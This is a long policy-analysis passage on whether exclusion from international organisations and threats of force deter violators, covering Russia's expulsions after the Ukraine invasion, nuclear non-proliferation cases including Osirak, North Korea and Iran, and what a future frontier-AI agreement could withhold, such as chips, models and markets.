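Neither case shows that a threat of force would have failed. On 8 December 2021 Biden said sending American troops to defend Ukraine was "not on the table". Ukraine did not belong to NATO, so no ally had promised to fight for it. Estonia and Latvia are also former Soviet republics with large Russian-speaking minorities, but they belong to NATO, and Russia did not invade them. That is consistent with military deterrence, though Russia may never have wanted them as much as it wanted Ukraine.

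Vedomosti's *Трамп* (2026) reports President Trump's claim that the war in Ukraine could have been avoided if Russia had stayed in the G8. Excluding Russia did deprive the other members of a place to talk to it, but Russia was a member when it seized Crimea, so membership did not restrain it then.

### Why the threats failed

An invasion can't be hidden, so poor detection doesn't explain why the threat of exclusion failed to deter Russia. The earlier model leaves three possible explanations, each with some evidence: the lost benefits (*V*) were too small, Russia doubted that others would act (*e*), or the prize (*g*) was too large.

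The memberships were certainly worth little compared with control of Ukraine. The World Bank, for example, had approved no new loans to Russia since 2014, so Russia lost very little when the Bank suspended its programmes in 2022. Russian officials now dismiss the G8. *Путин* (Kolinichenko, 2026) quotes Putin saying that Russia was never a full member. Russia's ambassador to Canada told reporters that the bodies with real authority are the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, according to *Посол РФ заявил, что Москва не заинтересована в возобновлении формата G8* (Aleshin, 2026).

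Officials have a reason to play down what they have lost. Russia worked to recover its vote in the Council of Europe's assembly, and in 2022 it pressed other governments not to suspend it from the Human Rights Council. Russia therefore placed some value on these memberships, but probably not enough to affect a decision about war.

Economic sanctions were a bigger threat, and Russia had prepared for them. After 2014 its central bank built its reserves up to more than $600 billion and cut the share it held in dollars. But Western governments had kept their warnings vague, and in March 2022 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody predicting sanctions could have imagined a freeze of those reserves. If he meant it, the penalty was larger than his government had expected, and the part it did not expect could not have deterred it.

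Russia also had grounds to doubt that others would act. The assembly had restored its vote in 2019 without obtaining any concession on Crimea. It had also suspended Russia's vote in 2000 over the war in Chechnya, then restored it nine months later while the fighting continued. The European Union still bought about 45 percent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021, though it had kept its economic sanctions over Ukraine in place since 2014.

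A threat of sanctions also deters less if a leader expects them anyway. Three days before the invasion, Putin said on television that the West would impose new sanctions in any case. If he believed that, holding back would not have spared him the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions would mean a loss of 36, and that a leader sees a 90 percent chance of them if he invades and a 70 percent chance if he does not. His expected loss is 32.4 if he invades and 25.2 if he does not. Invading therefore adds only 7.2 to his expected loss, which may not deter him even if he finds the threat credible.

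The last explanation is that no threat of this kind could have outweighed what Putin wanted. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, and on the day of the invasion he called the dispute "a matter of life and death" for Russia. He has continued the war despite the freezing of Russia's reserves and hundreds of thousands of Russian casualties.

But that persistence is weaker evidence than it looks. The first Russian columns drove towards Kyiv as if they expected a short campaign, and they withdrew after about five weeks. Putin may have accepted the risk of sanctions because he expected an easy victory. The harm to Russia he has accepted since then to avoid defeat does not show how much he would have accepted at the start.

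Losing memberships was too small a penalty to deter Russia, whatever it believed the other members would do. The economic threat might have deterred a government with less at stake, but Putin appears to have underestimated it, to have expected part of it to be carried out whatever he did, and to have counted on winning quickly. The assembly's decision to let Russia's delegation return in 2019 probably mattered less than Europe's dependence on Russian gas. Without records of what Putin's advisers told him, nobody can say how much weight each consideration had.

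### What exclusion changed afterwards

Exclusion has not made Russia stop either. It made its largest retreats under military pressure, from around Kyiv in the spring of 2022 and from the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson that autumn. The war was still going on in December 2026. Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reports that talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees.

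Russia also shows no interest in readmission. In October 2026 Lavrov rejected trading concessions on Ukraine for a return to the G8, according to Life.ru's *«Нам этого не надо»* (2026). Kommersant reports that a month later Trump called the G8 a stronger format than the G7. Russia has less reason to make concessions for its old seat when the G7's most powerful member already seems to want Russia back.

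The economic sanctions raised the cost of the war more than exclusion did, but by less than the governments imposing them had hoped. In the spring of 2022 forecasters expected the Russian economy to shrink by around 10 percent that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent and then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, helped by military spending. Few excluded states have had an alternative partner as good as China, whose trade with Russia rose from $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023.

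Many governments that condemned the invasion would not vote to exclude Russia. On 2 March 2022, 141 states in the UN General Assembly voted to deplore the invasion and five voted against. On 7 April only 93 voted to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, with 24 against and 58 abstaining. Bischoff records several objections, including Brazil's wish to wait for an investigation and Mexico's argument that inclusion strengthens international bodies and exclusion does not. The motion passed because abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds majority. In 2011 the Assembly had suspended Libya, a much weaker state, by consensus.

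Some restrictions on Russia outside politics are being lifted. In *No place for business as usual with Russia in international sport*, the Council of Europe's assembly (PACE) protests both a ruling that lets Russian teams return to international ice hockey and the choice of Moscow to host the 2030 world weightlifting championships.

European governments are also developing a sanctions "snapback" mechanism as part of their plans for peace talks (Nowakowsky, 2026, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*). Snapback usually means that sanctions lifted under an agreement will return if the other side breaks it. Such a rule could address both weaknesses of the earlier warnings by making the penalty more certain after a violation and less likely without one.

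### Does expulsion protect the organisation?

Many lawyers have opposed expulsion because it ends whatever influence an organisation still has over the offender. Three years before the invasion, Dzehtsiarou and Coffey argued that this objection applies more strongly to global bodies that exist to keep the peace than to the Council of Europe, because a regional human rights organisation depends on members that share its values. They proposed that the Council should expel a state when keeping it would damage the Council's reputation and effectiveness more than expelling it would.

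They doubted that expelling one member would lead others to leave, since the Council of Europe had survived Greece's departure. No other member left in the three years after Russia's expulsion. They were also unconvinced by the argument about losing Russia's budget contributions, because Russia accounted for 12.2 percent of the court's pending cases in 2017, slightly more than its share of the budget.

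Losing one member may make an institution less willing to confront others. After South Africa left the International Labour Organization in the 1960s under threat of expulsion, the organisation largely ignored Portugal's conduct in its African colonies, possibly because it was afraid of losing another member.

In *How to Deal With the Rotten Apple in the Basket?*, Stieger (2023) examined why the Baltic, Barents and Arctic councils stopped working with Russia. Twelve interviews with experts suggested that members mainly thought it wrong to continue, although what they stood to lose affected how far each council went. Officials may prefer to give principled reasons for their actions, but if the finding is right, their motive resembles the "little morality" in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model. Even so, most of Russia's fellow members acted on it only after a full-scale invasion.

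Buscemi sees a similar function in the measures of 2022, which let organisations restate their principles. She adds that this has less effect if others see a double standard, and that an organisation which takes sides gives up its role as a mediator. Five of the organisations had no explicit rule allowing the measures they took. The Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in defence of the rule of law, did have such a rule, but Völkerrechtsblog objects that the Council gave Russia no chance to reply and no way to challenge the decision in court.

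### What Russians lost

The expulsion also took away the right of people in Russia to complain to the European Court of Human Rights if Russian courts failed them. The court cannot hear complaints about anything Russia did after 16 September 2022. On that date 17,450 applications were pending, and Russia had yet to carry out 2,129 judgments and decisions in full, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). If the Council of Europe had let Russia's own notice of withdrawal run until 31 December, the court's jurisdiction would presumably have covered at least another three and a half months of Russia's conduct.

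Scholars disagree about how much the court could still have done for Russians. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey report that the Committee of Ministers had closed only 743 of 2,492 Russian cases. Russia often complied when a case was not politically sensitive, but in 2017 its constitutional court declared that Russia could not carry out a judgment awarding almost €2 billion in the case of the oil company Yukos. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey conclude that helping individuals could not justify keeping a member indefinitely if the court was failing to change the system. The legal scholar Jannika Jahn, whom Bischoff cites, argued in March 2022 that expulsion restricts legal protection just when people need it most.

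Losing this protection was a weak deterrent because the people who lost it had not ordered the invasion, and the government that had was glad to be free of the court. In June 2022 the Russian parliament voted to ignore any ruling issued after 15 March, so this part of *V* may even have been negative for the Kremlin. After its expulsion, Russia was still bound by the separate convention that lets European inspectors visit prisons and police cells. It then chose to leave that convention, and the withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

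## Nuclear weapons: exclusion and force against a decisive technology

Russia already had nuclear weapons when it invaded Ukraine, which is one reason no other government went to war with it. A state that acquires them becomes very dangerous to attack, so it can ignore other governments more often. Few technologies have come closer to giving a state a decisive advantage, although nuclear threats have had modest success in forcing concessions and a poor nuclear power still needs trade. Governments have used both exclusion and force to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

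### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withhold

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, may keep their arsenals but must pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states belong, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

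The treaty has no expulsion clause, and expelling a violator would release it from its promise. Members can instead withhold nuclear supplies. Under the IAEA's statute, its board reports violators to the UN Security Council and can stop technical help and ask for equipment back. The board can also recommend suspending a persistent violator's membership rights, but suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the agency's General Conference, in which every member has a seat. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, separate from the IAEA, to coordinate their sales. Since 1992 they have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that open all their nuclear sites to inspection.

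This penalty shuts a country out of the same field in which it broke the agreement, and it does little harm to a country without nuclear power stations. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that countries with nuclear power have more to lose from sanctions and attract closer scrutiny, and that these effects offset the technical help a civilian programme gives a military one.

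Suppliers have also made an exception for a country they wanted as a partner. In 2008, the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its inspection rule, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested more weapons in 1998. India regained access to foreign reactors and fuel after 34 years without giving up its bombs.

Kaplow (2015) finds that the non-proliferation agreements a state has joined also significantly affect how likely other governments are to take burdensome measures if it seeks the bomb. Those governments treat its memberships as evidence of whether pressure could change its mind.

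### Threatening to abandon an ally

American allies also risked losing American military protection, which mattered far more to them than nuclear supplies. The NPT did not create that protection, so withdrawing it is not exclusion from the treaty. But the United States reserves it for allies and can end it without using force, so the threat to withdraw it is more like exclusion than a general embargo.

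*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, by Gene Gerzhoy, traces West Germany's nuclear decisions from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that West German leaders never fully trusted the American security guarantee and kept seeking their own nuclear weapons. This challenges a prominent theory that allies will not seek the bomb as long as a powerful friend guarantees their security. In 1957 and 1958, West Germany planned to develop nuclear weapons jointly with France and Italy, until de Gaulle ended the project. In Gerzhoy's account, West Germany gave up seeking the bomb because the United States threatened to abandon it militarily. The threat worked because West Germany could not face the Soviet Union alone, and because American leaders made clear that they would stay if it complied. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969.

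This is a single case, and other factors also discouraged West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union strongly opposed a German bomb, and in the mid-1960s NATO gave West Germany a say in nuclear planning. But unlike statistics on imposed penalties, a case study can show what a government wanted before it held back.

The United States reduced its protection of South Korea before it attached conditions to it. In 1971 it withdrew about 20,000 of its 62,000 troops, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme soon afterwards. His government arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. After the Indian test, American officials looked more closely and discovered the programme. They warned that Park was endangering the whole relationship, including military protection and the financing of South Korea's next nuclear power station.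 South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Park's interest apparently revived when President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops, a plan he later dropped.

A threat of abandonment therefore has the unusual drawback that carrying it out raises the gain from cheating (*g* in the earlier model), because an unprotected state has more use for a bomb. A government that makes this threat needs to be believed without ever having to carry it out.

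Taiwan relied on American arms, and on American fuel for the reactors that produced about half its electricity by the mid-1980s. In 1976 it promised to stop work on extracting plutonium, but it later resumed in secret. In January 1988 the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. The Americans then insisted that Taiwan shut down its large research reactor, and it did. Taiwan was just as dependent on the United States when it broke its promise as when it shut down the reactor, so the better explanation for the shutdown is that the United States now had proof.

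### Programmes that never began

South Korea and Taiwan gave way to pressure after starting nuclear weapons programmes, which is uncommon. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, combined a statistical analysis of which countries sought nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000 with a dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He concludes that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The threat of sanctions became credible when Congress wrote it into law, requiring the government from 1976 to cut aid to countries that traded in technology for making bomb material without accepting full inspections.

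Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller's research. The rate fell from roughly one every two years to one every fifteen years or more. States that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one.

This is a real instance of the selection effect in the example of severe and mild penalties. Because countries that needed American trade and protection did not start weapons programmes, sanctions fell on isolated governments with little to lose, and mostly failed. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* also examines how the United States can reverse a programme, with case studies of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France. A dependent government may start a programme because it underestimates the risk of sanctions, then stop when it learns the threat is real.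 This would explain the programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, which both began before 1976.

The decline could have other causes. Countries that depend on the United States usually also have its protection, so they have less need for a bomb. The NPT was also gaining members in those years, and many of the countries most tempted by nuclear weapons had already tried to get them. The timing supports Miller's explanation, since American protection was just as available in the 1960s, when several friendly states had programmes. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* largely accepted the role he gives to sanctions. But with so many possible causes, no one can say how much of the decline American threats produced.

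The United States did not always apply the law. It cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, it needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. In 1981 it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in military and economic aid over six years. It stopped most aid in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998.

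### Bombing a nuclear programme

Exclusion can only punish a state for building a weapon, whereas bombing may also prevent it from finishing one. Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to a government, and there is a 40 percent chance that others will discover its programme and destroy it for good. The government's expected gain falls to 60, before counting the damage from the attack. If the strike only delays the bomb by five years, the bomb is still worth 59 today (at an annual discount factor of 0.9), and the expected gain falls only to about 84. The threat of bombing is therefore a much stronger deterrent if strikes end programmes than if they only delay them.

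Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers 1941 to 2000 and also includes cases in which governments seriously considered a strike. They found that the risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise act aggressively. The chance of an attack (*q*) therefore seems to rise with how dangerous other states think the weapon is.

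In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether bombing affects proliferation. The table lists some of the best-known attacks.

| Target | Attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's heavy-water supply in occupied Norway, 1943–44 | Sabotage and Allied bombing | Germany never completed a working reactor |
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Israeli air strike | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
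| Iraq, 1991 | Bombing during the Gulf War | Much of the programme survived; inspectors found and dismantled it |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, 2007 | Israeli air strike | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israeli and American air strikes | Heavy damage to enrichment plants; uranium unaccounted for |

Several of these outcomes had other causes. German scientists had made slow progress before the attacks in Norway, and Syria fell into civil war less than four years after losing its reactor. The Gulf War is the most instructive case, because the bombers missed sites that nobody outside Iraq knew about. Inspectors found those sites after Iraq lost the war and had to let inspectors in.

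### Did the strike on Osirak help Iraq or hinder it?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-supplied Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Many American officials later considered the strike a success. After the Gulf War Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making American forces' job easier.

The political scientist Dan Reiter disagreed in a policy brief, "The Osiraq Myth", which the blog Duck of Minerva summarizes. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012) sets out the technical part of Reiter's case. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, French technicians worked at the site, and the IAEA inspected it regularly. Even if Iraqi scientists had escaped detection, they would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

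In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack had more mixed effects. It set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. It also left Iraq without the reactor, so its scientists had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder. They wasted a great deal of effort, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

The disagreement is about what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel had not bombed the Osirak reactor. He might have started a weapons programme anyway, particularly during his long war with Iran. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, he ordered a crash effort to turn inspected reactor fuel into a bomb. If Osirak had been running, he would have had more material to seize, which is the best argument for the strike. But with the reactor in place, foreigners could have observed Iraq's nuclear work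 throughout the 1980s. On the evidence available, the strike delayed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another.

In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer distinguishes strikes on a research reactor, which may be only a distant step towards a weapon, from strikes on a state that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel. The two kinds of strike differ in how much time they gain and how the target responds. Osirak is an example of the first kind and Iran of the second.

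### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, mainly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. When inspectors began work in 1992, they found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A year later the IAEA's board stopped most technical assistance to the country, which left the agency within days.

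The United States then offered North Korea a reason to stay in the treaty. Under an agreement of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. The deal broke down in late 2002, when the Americans accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of that period in 1993.

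Other members had little left to withhold. The oil had already stopped, the reactors were far from finished, and North Korea had no nuclear trade worth protecting. China, its most important supplier of food and fuel, feared that the regime would collapse and opposed sanctions in the Security Council. In February 2003 the IAEA referred the case to the Council, which imposed no penalty until 2006. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October of that year, three years and nine months after leaving the treaty. Far heavier sanctions followed, and North Korea tested five more bombs.

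The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex in 1994. The main obstacle was that North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. By 2003, American intelligence also thought that North Korea might already have one or two bombs, and did not know where it was enriching uranium. South Korea's government opposed an attack, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation does not usually stop attackers, but the threat of retaliation on this scale appears to have been an exception.

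### Iran: from inspections to air strikes

Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970, and opponents of its government revealed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. American intelligence later judged that Iran had stopped designing weapons in the autumn of 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq. Fear of an attack may have contributed, but exposure also gave Iran a reason to stop. It kept enriching uranium through years of American and Israeli threats.

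Economic sanctions achieved more for a time. After heavy restrictions on its oil and banks, Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to accept closer inspection. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while Iran was still complying, which removed much of its reason to continue. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, it started enriching to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

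Diplomatic censure did not reverse this. When the IAEA's board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day, before the finding could lead to any penalty, and bombed Iran until 24 June. American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

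The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety and that Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions later that month. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's programme. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats continued. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

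A ceasefire began in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum. They disagreed about what it meant for inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, but that Iran would allow this only after a final agreement. Fighting resumed on 8 July.

By early December 2026 Iran had far less capacity to enrich uranium because the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack, and inspectors have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

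The agency has also lost track of the uranium. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. It contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and the IAEA counts 25 kg as enough for one weapon. If Iran enriched the uranium further, it would have enough for ten. ThePrint reported in February that the agency and Western governments believed most of it was still intact. Its status remained unresolved after the second round of bombing. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* reports that the agency's findings in June were almost the same as before the war.

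The IAEA is inspecting only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them (Rahman, 2026, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

Iran is still a member of the NPT, but its politicians are openly discussing withdrawal. In November, the head of parliament's national security committee said members would quickly pass a law to leave the treaty once the country's leaders decided to, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) links the debate to the US aim to end any Iranian nuclear programme, although the US midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now.

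The strikes therefore reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but also made it harder for other governments to see what Iran was doing. In the earlier model, they lowered the probability of detecting the next violation (*p*), which weakens every later threat, including that of more bombing. They also reduced the value of staying in the NPT, since membership had not protected Iran from attack. The IAEA has not reported that Iran is building a weapon, but it cannot confirm that the uranium is still in peaceful use.

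### Before, during and after a weapons programme

The threat of losing American trade and protection has its best record before a weapons programme begins. At that stage, a government that depends on the United States can avoid the penalty by doing nothing, and it has not yet invested scientists, factories or national pride in a programme. There is little evidence on whether the threat of force deters governments at the same stage, because states that say they never wanted a bomb rarely explain why. Using force that early looks unwise, because when Israel attacked the Osirak reactor, Iraq responded with a weapons programme.

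Once a programme was under way, American pressure stopped it in South Korea and Taiwan but not in Pakistan or North Korea. Libya is harder to classify because economic pressure and fear of force may both have contributed to its decision to give up its programme in December 2003. The decision followed years of sanctions, months of secret talks, the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts and the invasion of Iraq. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

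Force has delayed programmes more reliably than it has ended them. It gains the most time when a programme depends on one visible building that the state cannot easily replace, as in Syria. It gains less when the state has already made nuclear material and can move it, and when its engineers know how to rebuild the machines.

Neither exclusion nor force has yet disarmed a state that built its own nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the NPT in 1991. It was under heavy sanctions over apartheid, but it was also preparing for majority rule, and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola had removed its main military reason for having the bombs. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons they had inherited and did not fully control, in return for money and security assurances.

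The time to respond can also run out before a state has a bomb. In North Korea, mere suspicion that it already had one or two bombs made an attack more dangerous. In Iran, other governments cannot tell how much time remains, because they do not know where the uranium is or whether the plant at Isfahan works.

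## What an AI agreement could withhold from a violator, and what it could threaten

Nuclear weapons have had a treaty since 1970, but no binding international agreement limits how governments or companies develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. There is therefore nothing yet to expel a violator from.

The United States and China have not gone beyond statements of principle. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America no written statement from the talks mentions this.

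Other efforts are just as loose. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He hopes to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Semafor reports that China is promoting a global AI cooperation organisation. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it protects human rights and democracy and does not limit how powerful AI systems may become.

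### What members could withhold

The proposals made so far rely on five benefits that members could withhold from a violator.

| Benefit | Who controls it | How a violator could manage without it | What withholding it would cost members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Mainly the United States and Taiwan | Smuggling, its own chips, or those it already has | Lost sales |
| Chipmaking equipment | Mainly the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Building its own machines, which takes years | Lost sales |
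| Leading AI models | A few companies, most of them American | Models that anyone can download, or theft | Lost customers |
| Markets | Every large economy | Selling elsewhere | Dearer imports and possible retaliation |
| Safety research | Companies, universities and government institutes | Reading what is already public | A greater risk of accidents that harm everyone |

Chips are the easiest of these to withhold because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. This account of the supply chain comes from the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI.

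The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* credits these controls with much of the American lead in AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. Chip companies would benefit from looser controls. In December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia, Trump said the company could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He did not ask China to limit its AI development in return.

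Smugglers have also found ways round the controls. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against a Chinese electronics executive for allegedly diverting Nvidia servers to China for a company called Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that the smugglers allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after shipping the real ones, and that some buyers had ties to the Chinese military. If the allegations are true, inspectors who only count the machines in a warehouse can miss a violation.

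Smuggling on this scale may not be enough for a state that wants to lead in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that a secret programme using smuggled chips could not keep up with projects that operate openly. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

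China can also make its own chips, though it has lagged in quantity and quality. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Reuters reported that by December Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. The controls gave China a strong reason to develop its own chipmaking, much as the League's sanctions on Italy encouraged Germany to make its own fuel and rubber.

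Even a complete ban on chip sales would take time to hurt a violator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the violator owns a million chips and would have bought another half million each year. After one year of the ban it would still have two thirds of the chips it would otherwise have had, and after two years half.

A government also cannot threaten China with the loss of chips that its export controls already stop China from buying. Iran and North Korea had little to fear from the FATF's blacklist for the same reason. An agreement would have to give China reliable access to advanced chips before the other members could threaten to take it away.

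The threat to withhold chips also works in only one direction. Nobody could easily withhold them from the United States, which designs most of them and is the main military supporter of Taiwan, where they are made. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025, but that would be an economic sanction, because those exports are not a benefit of any AI agreement. If an agreement between the two countries relied on chips alone, China would have no equivalent penalty to impose if the United States broke it.

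### Access to models, markets and research

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off access to leading models. On 12 June it placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and ordered the company to deny them to foreign nationals. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that officials were worried about vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

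Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for its future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department could bring the controls back.

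This is the best available test of whether governments can withhold access to a model, although it was not a penalty for breaking an agreement. Withdrawing access from everyone was quick, but withdrawing it only from foreigners proved impossible at short notice. Members of an agreement would need a way to identify a violator's users, who could sign up through companies in other countries. The order also hurt allies that had done nothing wrong. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The more often a government uses such a power for its own purposes, the more other countries will spend on alternatives, and the less they will fear losing access.

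A state that lost access to the leading AI models would fall behind but would still have capable ones. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind the leading American models. Once Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it could no longer take the model back from anyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

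Markets are easier to close, because every government controls its own borders. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict sales of general-purpose AI models that break EU law. That penalty mainly hurts companies, and it would influence a government only as far as it cared about their exports. Goods designed or made with the help of AI would be much harder to exclude. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar ban, on electronics made using CFCs.

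Withholding safety research would be the weakest threat. Much of it is public, and members would endanger themselves by withholding the rest, since a state determined to build a dangerous system poses less risk to them if it knows how to control that system.

### Proposals built on exclusion

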